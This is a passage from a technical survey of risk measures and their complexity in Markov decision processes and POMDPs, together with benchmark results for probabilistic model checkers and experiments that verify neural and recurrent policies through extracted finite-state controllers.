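| Used on the first leg | Left | Arrives by corridor | Arrives by lift |
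|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Always | With probability 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | Never | With probability 1/2 |

The robot should take the corridor if it has 4 units left and the lift if it has 2. It then stays within its budget with probability 3/4. Any policy that ignores the remaining charge, even a randomised one, succeeds with probability 1/2. The example's numbers come from *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014).

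The corridor uses 3 units on average and the lift 3.5, so a policy with minimum expected cost always takes the corridor, but this is not the policy that stays on budget most often. That policy uses 9 units in a quarter of its runs, while the corridor policy never uses more than 6. Their CVaRs at the 25 per cent level are 9 and 6. A budget requirement counts every overrun equally, so it suits a robot that stops when its battery is empty better than one that can borrow charge with a penalty.

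Optimising CVaR also requires tracking the cost accumulated so far. The CVaR of the total cost C at level p is the minimum, over all cutoffs v, of v + (1/p) · E[max(C − v, 0)]. For a fixed v, the policy has to minimise the expected amount by which C exceeds v, so its best next action depends on how close the accumulated cost is to v.

The standard method adds a counter to the state to track how much of the budget has been used. A budget of 5 needs six copies of the model, one for each amount from 0 to 5, plus an end state for runs that go over budget. The usual linear program then finds the best policy. A budget of B needs about B copies, so the running time is polynomial in B but exponential in the number of digits of B, as with a horizon written in binary.

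### Complexity of budget questions

Haase and Kiefer ask whether the total cost meets a condition with at least a given probability. The condition may combine several inequalities, such as "at most 500, or between 800 and 900". All numbers are written in binary, and every policy has to reach the end state with probability 1.

| Model | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Markov chain without loops | PP-complete |
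| Markov chain | In PSPACE, at least as hard as PosSLP |
| MDP without loops | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP | EXPTIME-complete |

The classes in the MDP rows are the same whether the question is about some policy or all policies. The Markov chain rows show that fixing the policy no longer makes verification easy. Suppose a chain passes through 30 states and flips a coin in each to decide whether to incur that state's cost. The total cost can take up to 2^30 values, about a billion. Finding the probability of staying within the budget means counting the subsets of costs whose sum is small enough. This makes the problem hard for PP, the class of problems that ask whether most random outcomes meet a condition.

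PosSLP asks whether an arithmetic circuit with addition, subtraction and multiplication outputs a positive number. The output can be far too long to write down, since squaring 2 thirty times in a row gives a number with about 323 million digits. Haase and Kiefer turn any such circuit, once it is in a standard form without subtraction, into a Markov chain with loops and a target cost. The probability that the chain's total cost equals the target is a fixed fraction of the circuit's output, so comparing two such probabilities compares the outputs of two circuits. PosSLP is in PSPACE, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

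The PSPACE-hardness proof for MDPs without loops starts from a game in which the agent's choice and a coin flip alternately determine whether the next number on a list is added to a running total. It is PSPACE-complete to decide whether the agent can make the total equal a target T however the coin lands. A budget sets an upper limit on the total but no lower limit, so an agent trying only to stay within budget would never add a number.

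Haase and Kiefer therefore give the agent a reason to accumulate cost. Each unit of cost brings a tiny chance 1/M of ending the run immediately, which counts as a success if the total is still within budget. Runs that reach the end of the list always exceed the budget. An agent that accumulates a total cost of C within the budget succeeds with probability about C/M. Its best policy aims for exactly the budget, so the probability of success shows whether the agent can always hit T.

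For MDPs with loops, the EXPTIME-hardness proof relies on requiring the total to equal a target exactly, which takes two inequalities. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the problem is also EXPTIME-hard with a single inequality, "at most B". That version is PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME.

The related quantile problem is to find the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability, which for a single policy is its VaR. A verifier can solve it by binary search, checking at each step whether a budget suffices with that probability. Haase and Kiefer give a formula for a budget that is always large enough and has polynomially many digits, so the search needs only polynomially many checks. For example, searching a range of a billion budgets takes 30 checks.

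Deciding whether some policy stays within a single budget with probability 1 takes polynomial time. But if each step also earns a utility, deciding whether some policy gains at least U while spending at most C with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete.

Rounding can make the counter manageable. A 50 watt-hour battery holds 180,000 joules, so counting in joules multiplies the size of the model by about 180,000. Counting in units of 100 joules, with each step's energy use rounded up, reduces the factor to about 1,800. Rounding up never lowers the calculated probability of running out, so a proof that this probability is below a limit remains valid. Over a run of 100 steps, rounding adds at most 10,000 joules, or 5.6 per cent of the battery's capacity.

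### Risk measures that need no counter

A policy that optimises entropic risk doesn't need to remember past costs. The exponential turns sums into products, so e^(θ(spent + future)) = e^(θ · spent) · e^(θ · future). The factor for the cost already spent is the same for every available action, so the best action doesn't depend on it. Latha and colleagues list the threshold problem for the entropic risk of total reward in MDPs as polynomial. The variance doesn't factor this way, because the effect of a further cost on the squared distance from the mean depends on the total so far. They list the threshold problem with a variance penalty as EXPTIME-hard and in NEXPTIME.

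Another option is to apply the risk measure at every step instead of once to the total cost. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues, 2019) studies nested measures of the form ρ(c₀ + ρ(c₁ + ρ(c₂ + …))), where ρ might be the CVaR over the next step. Value iteration works for these measures if each step applies ρ to the next state's value instead of taking the expectation, so in an MDP the policy needs only the current state.

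The nested CVaR can be much larger than the ordinary CVaR of the total cost. Suppose each of 20 independent steps costs 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At the 10 per cent level, each step has a CVaR of 1, so the nested CVaR is 20, which is the total cost when every step fails. The ordinary CVaR of the total is about 4.6. A certifier who sets a limit on the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs needs the ordinary CVaR, because using the nested one would mean rejecting many acceptable policies.

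### Costs that can fall again

In the budget problems so far, costs only accumulate. If the robot can recharge or earn refunds, the total can also fall. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2020) connects this case to the Skolem problem, an old problem in number theory.

A linear recurrence computes each member of a sequence as a fixed weighted sum of the previous few. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. The Skolem problem is to decide whether a given sequence of this kind ever contains 0, and the Positivity problem is to decide whether all its members are at least 0. A program can compute the members one by one and stop if it finds a negative one, but even if the first billion are not negative, the next may be. Piribauer and Baier wrote that the decidability of both problems had been open for many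 decades. Any algorithm for the Positivity problem could also be used to solve the Skolem problem.

They show that an algorithm for the CVaR of total reward in MDPs with positive and negative rewards would solve the Positivity problem. The construction works as follows:

1. Two thirds of all runs go straight to the end with a total of 0. At the 50 per cent level, the VaR is then 0 under every policy, and the CVaR depends only on the expected size of negative totals.
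2. The other runs first collect a random positive reward, which can be any whole number n. The agent then chooses between two states, s and t.
3. The rest of the MDP makes the advantage of t over s, as a function of the reward collected so far, follow the given recurrence.
4. Always choosing t is therefore optimal exactly when no member of the sequence is negative. The CVaR of this policy is a rational number that a program can compute, and some policy does better exactly when the sequence has a negative member.

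Any algorithm for the CVaR problem would also settle the Positivity and Skolem problems, but this doesn't prove that the CVaR problem is undecidable. The hardness applies only to exact comparison with a strict threshold, so it doesn't rule out computing the best CVaR to within 0.001. A modified version of the construction applies to the expected total among the runs that reach the goal, and to requirements that a property hold for more than a given fraction of the time.

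If no reward is negative, the CVaR problem is solvable in exponential time. An optimal policy can then ignore how much reward it has collected once the total passes a computable saturation point, so the counter tracking that total needs to go only that far.

### Risk measures in POMDPs

In a POMDP, the two-counter construction makes it undecidable whether the best probability of reaching a target is above b or at most a, for any rational a and b with 0 < a < b < 1. Latha and colleagues extended this result from probabilities to risk measures in October 2026. Suppose the agent earns a reward v for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. If a policy reaches the target with probability p, any risk measure that depends only on the reward distribution is then a function of p.

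If this function never decreases as p grows and isn't constant between 0 and 1, no algorithm can solve the threshold problem. For CVaR at the 5 per cent level, the function is 0 up to p = 0.95 and then rises linearly to v. It equals 0.2v at p = 0.96 and 0.8v at p = 0.99. An algorithm that could decide whether the best CVaR exceeds 0.5v could therefore distinguish a best probability above 0.99 from one of at most 0.96.

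The result holds for total and average reward, for strict and non-strict thresholds, and even for POMDPs with a single observation. It covers CVaR, entropic risk, VaR and the variance penalty. The variance penalty is covered despite the lottery-ticket flaw because the condition has to hold for only one value of v, and the flaw disappears when v is small. The result doesn't cover the worst outcome with positive probability. That measure stays at 0 for every p below 1, so comparing it with a threshold here amounts to almost-sure reachability, which is decidable.

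With discounting, the reward depends on when the agent reaches the target, so it can take more than two values. A simple argument still works for CVaR, because the CVaR of a nonnegative reward at the 5 per cent level is positive exactly when the reward is positive with probability above 0.95, however small the reward is. Whether some policy has a positive CVaR is therefore undecidable for every rational discount factor and every rational level between 0 and 1.

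| Measure in a POMDP | Total or average reward | Discounted, strict threshold | Discounted, non-strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Undecidable | Undecidable | Open |
| CVaR | Undecidable | Undecidable | Open |
| Mean with variance penalty | Undecidable | Open | Open |
| Entropic risk | Undecidable | Open | Open |

As with expected reward, algorithms can approximate all four discounted values to any precision and decide all four threshold problems over a fixed number of steps, though these fixed-horizon problems are PSPACE-hard.

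Undecidability in POMDPs extends to nested risk measures, because expected discounted cost is one of them. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore search only among finite-state controllers. Their method uses convex optimisation to compute an upper bound on a controller's nested risk, and adds memory nodes to lower that bound.

A certifier who has a finite-state controller can compute its ordinary CVaR, because the induced Markov chain contains the hidden states. This takes polynomial time if the payoff depends only on where a run ends. If the payoff is an accumulated cost, the certifier has to add a counter for the cost so far to the chain's state. For a 1,000-state POMDP and a 50-node controller, a counter that goes up to 2,000 turns the 50,000 state-node pairs into about 100 million states. If costs are never negative, the counter never goes down, so the certifier can solve the equations one cost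 level at a time, with 50,000 unknowns per level. The result is exact even for accidents so rare that a million test runs might not contain one.

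## Measured speed and accuracy of probabilistic model checkers

Complexity bounds cover whole families of models, so a certifier with one model also needs to know how long a program will take and whether its answer will be right. These programs are probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM, Storm and mcsta, which compute a probability or an expected reward from a model and a requirement. On benchmark models, value iteration solves far more cases within a time limit than linear programming, even though its worst-case time is exponential and linear programming's is polynomial. But value iteration can stop far from the right answer without warning.

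### Stopping too early

Suppose a machine finishes its job with probability 10^(−7) in each step, breaks down with probability 10^(−7), and otherwise stays as it is. Both outcomes are equally likely, so it eventually finishes with probability 0.5. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 and reaches 10^(−7) after one round. A program that stops when no estimate changes by more than 10^(−6) therefore reports 10^(−7) instead of 0.5.

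Many tools divide the change by the new estimate before comparing it with 10^(−6). With this test, the program runs for about 912,000 rounds and reports 0.083, a sixth of the true value. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out that most probabilistic model checkers use 10^(−6) by default, and that this number generally has no formal relation to the final error. In most case studies, the estimates converge quickly enough that the problem goes unnoticed.

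The error matters most when the target is an accident, because the estimates approach the true probability from below and a program that stops too early understates the risk.

### Four repairs

**Interval iteration** is value iteration with a second sequence of estimates that approaches the true value from above. In the machine example, where that sequence starts at 1, the gap after n rounds is (1 − 2 · 10^(−7))^n, so guaranteeing an error of at most 10^(−6) takes about 66 million rounds. This is quick for a single state, but it would take more than a week on a large model if each round took 10 milliseconds.

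**Optimistic value iteration** runs ordinary value iteration until it stops, adds a small amount to every estimate, and updates the resulting guesses. If no guess rises, all of them are upper bounds, for the same reason that a feasible solution of the linear program is an upper bound. In the example, an update raises any guess below 0.5 and lowers any guess above it. The first guess, about 10^(−6), rises, so the program continues with a stricter stopping rule.

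**Sound value iteration** also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided. After one step, the machine has finished with probability 10^(−7) and is undecided with probability 1 − 2 · 10^(−7). An undecided machine is back where it started, so the value must be 10^(−7) / (2 · 10^(−7)) = 0.5, and the method needs only one round. With many states, this quotient varies by state, and its smallest and largest values give the bounds.

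Exact arithmetic replaces rounded decimals with fractions of unlimited length. Storm can combine it with policy iteration or with rational search, which looks for a simple fraction near the floating-point estimate and checks whether it solves the equations. Long fractions make both methods slow.

### The QComp competitions

QComp 2019, the first tool competition in this field, ran nine tools on 100 instances, each consisting of a model with fixed parameters and one question about it. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020), written by Storm's developers, reproduces the competition's data and reports that Storm solved more instances than the other general-purpose model checkers and was generally faster. The 2020 edition used the same 100 instances and focused on the tools' correctness guarantees. Neither edition declared a winner. *Tools at the Frontiers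 of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports that some specialised tools far outperformed all others on the tasks they specialise in.

Their report covers the 2023 edition, which turned to harder questions, with 19 tools in ten categories. Six categories included experiments:

| Category | Instances |
|---|---|
| Building the state space | 229 |
| Several objectives at once | 66 |
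| Long-run average reward | 20 |
| Stochastic games | 16 |
| Rare events | 10 |
| POMDPs | 3 |

The competition's long-run average category included tools built on different ideas, among them Storm, MultiGain (an extension of PRISM for several average rewards) and PET, which explores only part of a model. The competition did not compare performance on parametric models, uncertain probabilities, infinite-state models or LTL, whose worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

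### Eighty instances with a 15-minute limit

*The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, March 2026) is the most detailed comparison of algorithms for plain MDPs. It is a journal paper that revises a 2023 conference paper. Its main benchmark set has 80 instances, 35 on reachability and 45 on expected reward. Each run was limited to 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A result counted as wrong if it differed from a reference value by more than 0.1 per cent.

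| Method (tool) | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration (Storm) | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Ordinary value iteration (mcsta) | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Optimistic value iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Interval iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi (Storm) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming with HiGHS (mcsta) | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Exact policy iteration (Storm) | 50 | 0 | 30 |
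| Exact rational search (Storm) | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Exact linear programming with SoPlex (Storm) | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Nine of the 80 instances have no reference value, so a wrong answer on one of them would count as correct. The results also depend on the tool's settings. Exact policy iteration solved only 27 instances until the tool split each model into strongly connected components and solved them one at a time. Linear programming also benefits from this step.

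In Storm, the repaired versions of value iteration were somewhat slower than the ordinary one but solved more instances correctly. In mcsta, optimistic iteration gave 2 wrong results, sound iteration 13 and interval iteration 12. The last two did worse than ordinary value iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect bugs in the code that merges end components, which a proof that the algorithm is sound wouldn't rule out.

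No method was best on every model. The guide recommends optimistic value iteration as a default, but choosing the fastest method for each model would save a lot of time. On a separate set of 200 models from a runtime monitor, value iteration gave many wrong answers, while policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better. These models contain many transitions back to the initial state, which slow convergence.

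Storing the states in a random order made value iteration two to eight times slower than storing them in the default order. Hardware had a smaller effect, but for some pairs of machines, two algorithms differed in speed by 30 per cent on one machine and hardly at all on the other in more than ten benchmarks.

### A small model on which floating-point methods fail

Linear programming and policy iteration are exact in theory, but most implementations round their numbers. Hartmanns and colleagues test them on a family of models with two chains of n states, one leading to success and the other to failure. A fair coin decides which chain the agent enters. In each state, the agent can either try to step forward, which works with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns it to the start, or jump, which ends the run in success or failure with equal probability. The best policy is to keep stepping forward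 except in the last state before failure, where the agent should jump. This policy succeeds with probability 2/3.

| Method | Largest n with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Linear programming with Gurobi, COPT or CPLEX | 18 |
| Policy iteration (Storm) | 20 |
| Linear programming with HiGHS or Mosek | 22 |
| Linear programming with SoPlex in floating-point mode | 34 |

The model for n = 19 has only 39 states. Solvers accept a solution if it violates each inequality by less than a tolerance, which is 10^(−6) by default in Gurobi. Assigning the start state the value 1/2, which is what always jumping achieves, violates its inequality by only 2^(−(n+1)). At n = 19 this is about 9.5 · 10^(−7), just below the default tolerance, so the solver accepts the wrong value. With a tolerance of 10^(−9), the tightest that Gurobi allows, the wrong value appears at n = 29.

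Ordinary value iteration gives 0.5 for n = 20. The sound variants give correct answers but take too long for larger n, and floating-point rounding would eventually stop their progress. Storm's exact engine remains correct but takes longer.

Tolerances also matter on ordinary models. On the set of 80 instances, Gurobi gave nine wrong answers at a tolerance of 10^(−3), one at 10^(−6) and none at 10^(−9), while its total running time rose only from 209 to 225 minutes. HiGHS gave no wrong answers at 10^(−6) but two at 10^(−7), so a tighter tolerance doesn't always reduce errors.

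Policy iteration has a similar weakness when it solves the induced Markov chains only approximately, because a small error can hide the advantage of a better action. Hartmanns and colleagues construct an MDP in which, however small the permitted error, policy iteration can stop at a policy with value 0.1 although another has value 0.5.

### Certificates that a verified program checks

A certifier need not trust the solver if a separate program checks its result. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list four sources of error: programming mistakes, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in external software such as linear-programming solvers. Checking their certificates reveals a wrong bound whatever its source.

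The certificate for an upper bound on the maximum probability of reaching a target is a feasible solution of the linear program. The checker tests its feasibility state by state.

Certificates for lower bounds need more data because of end components. The robot beside the stairwell can dash, creep or wait, and its best probability of reaching the charger is 0.95. If a faulty tool claims a lower bound of 1, a simple check accepts it, because waiting leads back to the start, whose claimed value is 1. The certificate therefore also gives each state an upper bound on its distance to the target, counting only actions that don't lower the claimed value. Dashing and creeping would lower it to 0.9 and 0.98, which leaves only waiting, and that never reaches the charger. No finite distance is valid, so the checker rejects the claim. For the correct bound of 0.95, creeping keeps the value at 0.95 and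 can reach the charger in one step, so the distance is 1.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues proved these rules correct in Isabelle/HOL, which checks proofs by machine, and generated the checker from that formal development. They also extended Storm's interval iteration to produce certificates, and used the extended version to certify the reference results of the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, the source of QComp's 100 instances. They describe the extra computation as small. Checking a certificate takes only simple operations on each state and its transitions, so the work doesn't depend on how many rounds the solver needed.

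A certificate applies only to the model that the checker reads, so it does not detect errors made in translating a design into that model. Comparing results from two tools on the same model helps find such errors. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) introduced a file format that makes this comparison easier, since PRISM, Storm and mcsta can all read and write it.

### Bounds for POMDPs

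PRISM and Storm can bound the value of a POMDP by solving a finite MDP of beliefs, while Paynt, another tool in the 2023 competition, searches directly for finite-state controllers. The competition included only three POMDP instances, so it provides little evidence of how the gap between lower and upper bounds grows with model size. Its organisers describe tool support for POMDPs and other advanced models as in its infancy.

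The number of beliefs limits how far these bounds can scale. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible beliefs over 3 hidden states, 92,378 over 10 and about 20 million over 20. Halving the step to tighten the bounds raises the number for 10 hidden states to about 10 million. Standard value iteration on MDPs runs out of time or memory beyond a few million states, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024). The tools build only beliefs that can occur, so they need far fewer for a robot that is never unsure between more than a few positions.

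A gap between the lower and upper bounds can still be narrow enough for certification. If the limit on the probability of a fall is 0.01, an upper bound of 0.008 on the worst policy's risk shows that the limit is met, even if the lower bound is 0.001. With bounds of 0.001 and 0.05, the risk could be above or below the limit.

### Worst cases and missing benchmarks

The measurements are compatible with the theorems because benchmark models rarely have the structure that makes value iteration slow. The method with the better worst-case bound also did worse in linear programming. Gurobi solved 42 of the 80 instances with a polynomial-time barrier method and 47 with the dual simplex method, which can take exponential time.

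A better worst-case bound can also make little difference to measured speed. Chatterjee and colleagues tested value iteration with guessing, which has a better bound for Markov chains, against existing forms of value iteration on 474 benchmark instances. All methods finished within a tenth of a second on 170 instances, and their running times were within 10 per cent of each other on another 135. The new method was fastest on 86, by an average factor of at least 1.27.

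Benchmark sets also leave out the hardest models by design. Hartmanns and colleagues chose their 80 instances from those that at least one algorithm had solved within 120 seconds, and considered only models that Storm and mcsta could each build within five minutes. The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set contains no troublesome end components, so the 2023 guide could not test how well tools handle them. The revised guide added 12 instances chosen to test this, and some of its gridworlds also have such end components.

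The reported running times exclude building the model, which requires running the network in every reachable state when certifying a trained neural policy. The guide's accuracy figures also leave out errors when the computed and reference values are both below 10^(−8), so they do not show whether a tool can reliably check that an accident has a probability of at most 10^(−9).

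## Experiments that verify trained policies

Model checking a neural network policy requires building a Markov chain from the network and its environment. For a network without memory, this takes one query per reachable state, and researchers have built chains with over a million states this way. A recurrent network usually has too many possible memory values for this approach, so researchers extract a small finite-state controller from it and verify that instead. The resulting guarantee covers only the controller.

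### Querying the network in every reachable state

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects policy training to the model checker Storm. The environment must be an MDP written in PRISM's modelling language. Starting from the initial state, the tool runs the network to get its chosen action, then adds the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left, then passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm. The tool uses only the network's chosen actions, so the network can have any architecture.

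One of their environments is Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent has to reach a Frisbee without falling into the water. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and otherwise slips to one side. After 100,000 training episodes, the network still fell into the water with probability 0.18. The linear program for the full MDP shows that no policy has a risk below 3/17, about 0.176, so the remaining risk comes from the ice and more training wouldn't reduce it.

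| Environment | States and transitions of the MDP | States and transitions of the chain | Building | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17; 152 | 14; 34 | 0.25 s | below 1 s |
| Taxi | 8,576; 39,608 | 252; 507 | 4.8 s | below 1 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1.08 million; 118.6 million | 1.00 million; 29.3 million | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1.89 million; 212.0 million | 1.77 million; 52.4 million | 3,909 s | 314 s |
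| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3.15 million; 359.8 million | 2.99 million; 89.2 million | 6,619 s | failed |

Gross and colleagues ran these tests on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. For the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could check the Markov chain left by fixing the policy. Fixing the policy removed three quarters of the transitions but only 7 per cent of the states. In the taxi environment it removed 97 per cent of the states, because the trained taxi visits only a small part of the model. Building the large chains took more than ten times as long as checking them.

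The tool can also handle imprecise sensors. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, the tool allows every action that the network would choose at any of the three. This gives a small MDP instead of a Markov chain, and its lowest and highest probabilities bound the taxi's behaviour whichever of these actions it takes.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied COOL-MC to an MDP of sepsis treatment in intensive care, which other researchers had built from about 17,000 patient records. The trained network achieves the highest survival probability possible in this MDP. Earlier work on learned sepsis treatment estimated a policy's value statistically from patient records, so the estimates vary with the sample. The Markov chain induced by the policy gives an exact probability, but the MDP's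 transition probabilities are themselves estimated from the same kind of records, and errors in them carry over to the exact figure.

The network's inputs also limit the result. Each MDP state stands for a cluster of similar patients, and the network receives 47 typical measurements for that cluster, so the verifier never tests what the network recommends for a patient whose measurements differ from the typical ones. Gross also removed or shuffled individual inputs to see which mattered and found that the network relies mainly on previous doses and much less on the patient's changing condition. The survival probability does not show this, and Gross warns that such a policy may not generalise beyond its training data.

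### Reading a controller out of a recurrent network

The memory of a recurrent network is a list of real numbers, its hidden state, and in practice it may never repeat exactly. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, replace it with a small set of memory nodes:

1. They insert a second small network that compresses the hidden state into a few units, each of which can only take the values −1, 0 and 1. With three units there are at most 27 memory nodes.
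2. They run the modified network in the POMDP and record each memory node, action, observation and next memory node. These records form the controller's transition table.
3. They query the network's output for every memory node and observation to get the action probabilities.
4. They combine the controller with the POMDP and give the resulting chain to the model checker PRISM.

If the controller fails the requirement, the model checker's results show which pairs of memory node and POMDP state are critical. The method then measures the entropy of the controller's choices there, meaning how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. Nearly uniform choices suggest that the network has not learned which action to take, so the method trains it on more data that starts from the critical states. If the choices are clear but wrong, the method adds memory nodes to the controller.

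In one example, an agent has to reach a target with probability 0.9 but can't tell three states apart. A one-node controller that always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its choices have entropy 0, so the method adds a node. A two-node controller that alternates between up and down meets the requirement.

The extra training data come from a policy that sees the full state, which is a weakness when an agent has to gather information. For example, an agent that knows where the tiger is never needs to listen. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) used similar data in an earlier version of the method, with hand-designed memory updates. That version did poorly on a task in which a rover can check whether a rock is valuable, because the checking action never appeared in the training data.

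The 2020 paper's abstract claims an advantage of three orders of magnitude over traditional methods, with results within 2 per cent of optimal benchmark values. The results support a narrower claim. The main text describes the advantage as one of scale, and the largest navigation problem has about 160,000 states, roughly 600 times as many as the largest that the solver PRISM-POMDP completed, which has 256. The extraction method was at most 26 times faster than PRISM-POMDP on problems that both could solve. Another solver, SolvePOMDP, was faster than the extraction method on every problem it could solve.

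| Problem | Extracted controller: expected cost, time | SolvePOMDP: expected cost, time | Extra cost of the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (1) | 4.33, 80 s | 4.30, 0.3 s | 0.7% |
| Maze (5) | 13.29, 160 s | 12.04, 134 s | 10% |
| Grid (4) | 4.20, 124 s | 4.13, 0.7 s | 1.7% |
| Grid (5) | 5.91, 250 s | 5.42, 2 s | 9% |

On the larger problems, neither solver produced a value for comparison, so the gap between those controllers and the optimum is unknown. Extraction still improved on the hand-designed memory from 2019 on these problems. On a maze with 38 states, the expected cost fell from 100.2 to 23.0, with 5 memory nodes instead of 11.

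### Learning controllers from samples in 2026

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train the recurrent network by ordinary reinforcement learning in a fast simulator of the POMDP, so they don't need a policy that sees the state. They then extract a controller in one of two ways.

One way to extract a finite-memory controller from a trained network is to use an automata-learning algorithm called Alergia. It arranges sampled runs in a tree, so that runs with the same beginning share a branch. If a statistical test finds no difference between the network's behaviour after two points in the tree, the algorithm merges them, and the merged points become the controller's memory nodes. The other way is to train a surrogate, a second network that imitates the first but whose memory can take only a chosen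 number of values. Running the surrogate once for each combination of memory value and observation gives the controller's table.

They compared these controllers with those of SAYNT, a solver that combines belief exploration with a search for controllers, with a time limit of 30 minutes. Training took about 23 minutes and extraction 2 to 8. The results for their method are averages over the middle half of ten training runs, and higher values are better throughout:

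| Model | States | SAYNT | Network, simulated | Alergia controller | Surrogate controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks (reward) | 11,000 | −36.9 | −48.2 | −51.5 | −48.7 |
| Network (reward) | 117,000 | −16.1 | −12.6 | −13.8 | −12.7 |
| Evade (probability) | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone (probability) | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

SAYNT, which plans with the full model, did clearly better than the extracted controllers on the rocks problem, the second smallest of seven, but the extracted controllers did better on the five larger ones. The surrogate controllers had only three memory nodes each, while the Alergia controllers had between 4 and 20 and took up to six times as long to verify.

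Chakraborty and colleagues' program, CPLUS, learns a controller without a neural network, using DESPOT, a planner that picks an action by sampling possible futures. CPLUS runs DESPOT on selected sequences of observations, records the chosen actions in a table and builds a controller that matches them. Storm then computes the probability that this controller stays safe. If the probability is too low, Storm returns a set of unsafe runs. CPLUS looks for a point in these runs where the controller and DESPOT choose different actions, adds that case to the table and repeats the process.

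For example, a robot on a grid has to stay safe with probability above 0.7, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The first controller always moves right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid, which happens with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. After one correction, a four-node controller moves right three times and then goes back and forth between two safe cells, which keeps the robot safe with probability at least 0.729.

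Any controller that CPLUS returns meets the requirement, because Storm has checked it. CPLUS is certain to return one only if DESPOT's own policy needs finite memory and meets the requirement with some margin. The baselines were Paynt, which searches through controllers of growing size, and Storm's belief exploration. CPLUS and Paynt had 600 seconds for each problem:

- In a hallway with 154 states, where the robot has to count 50 moves, CPLUS found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds and Paynt found none. Storm took about a second.
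- In a card game where the agent has to remember what it has drawn, CPLUS found a 356-node controller in 225 seconds and Paynt again found none.
- On five random 20 × 20 grids with a safety threshold of 0.5, Paynt found one-node controllers for four of them in about 0.01 seconds. CPLUS found none, and Storm's controllers had a safety probability of 0 despite exploring about three million beliefs.

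These models have at most a few hundred states, far fewer than the models of Hudák and colleagues. CPLUS also slows down as the number of possible observations grows. For the hallway, Chakraborty and colleagues had to require arrival within 100 steps, because CPLUS doesn't handle reachability without a time limit. A controller that meets this stricter requirement also meets the original one.

### The controller's certificate and the network

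In all these experiments, the model checker verifies the extracted or learned controller. Carr and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that the guarantees don't directly carry over to the network. Chakraborty and colleagues write that extraction from recurrent networks provides no formal guarantees. That is true of the network, but Carr and colleagues did obtain guarantees for the controller they checked.

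Hudák and colleagues measure the mismatch by comparing the network's value, estimated from 512 simulated runs of typically at most 600 steps, with the controller's value, which they compute exactly. For the drone, the network scored 0.61 and the controllers 0.58. An estimate of 0.61 from 512 runs has a margin of error of about ±0.04 at 95 per cent confidence, so the runs of a single network couldn't establish a gap this small. Averaging over several training runs narrows the margin.

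The performance gap between a neural network policy and the surrogate controller extracted from it can be much larger when one policy has to work in many variants of a POMDP. In one such problem with 7,056 variants, the gap grew as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues retrained the surrogate without restricting its memory to a few values, it matched the network, so the small memory had caused the gap. Extraction can still beat other methods on such problems. On one with 400 variants, the surrogate controllers had an average worst-case reward of −87, against −2,114 for an earlier method, though that method was so slow on this problem that it was limited to a single memory node.

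Two policies with similar values may still fail in different situations. A more informative test than comparing values is to run the network in simulation and check at every step whether the controller would have done the same. The network's failure probability is at most the controller's plus the probability that the two disagree during a run. Suppose the controller has a verified failure probability of 0.1 per cent and the network's must be at most 1 per cent. For the bound to guarantee this, the two can disagree in at most 0.9 per cent of runs, and showing that at 95 per cent confidence takes 332 runs without any disagreement. Testing the network directly for a failure rate below 1 per cent takes only 299 runs without a failure, so the controller doesn't help here.

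The controller is more useful if it replaces the network, because the certificate then applies to the policy in use and each step needs only a table lookup, whereas a planner like DESPOT has to search at every step. However, the controller performs somewhat worse than the network, as with the drone. The table also needs a finite list of observations, so if the robot uses a camera, the certificate doesn't cover the program that turns images into observations unless the model includes that program's errors.

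The model being verified also needs to include the software between the policy and the motors. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle with a path planner, a safety system that braked when the vehicle strayed from its path, and a limit on steering speed. Each part was simple, but in a tight turn the steering limit could send the vehicle towards a concrete barrier, and braking tightened the limit further. A Markov chain built from the planner alone would miss this interaction.

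### Testing the network in simulation

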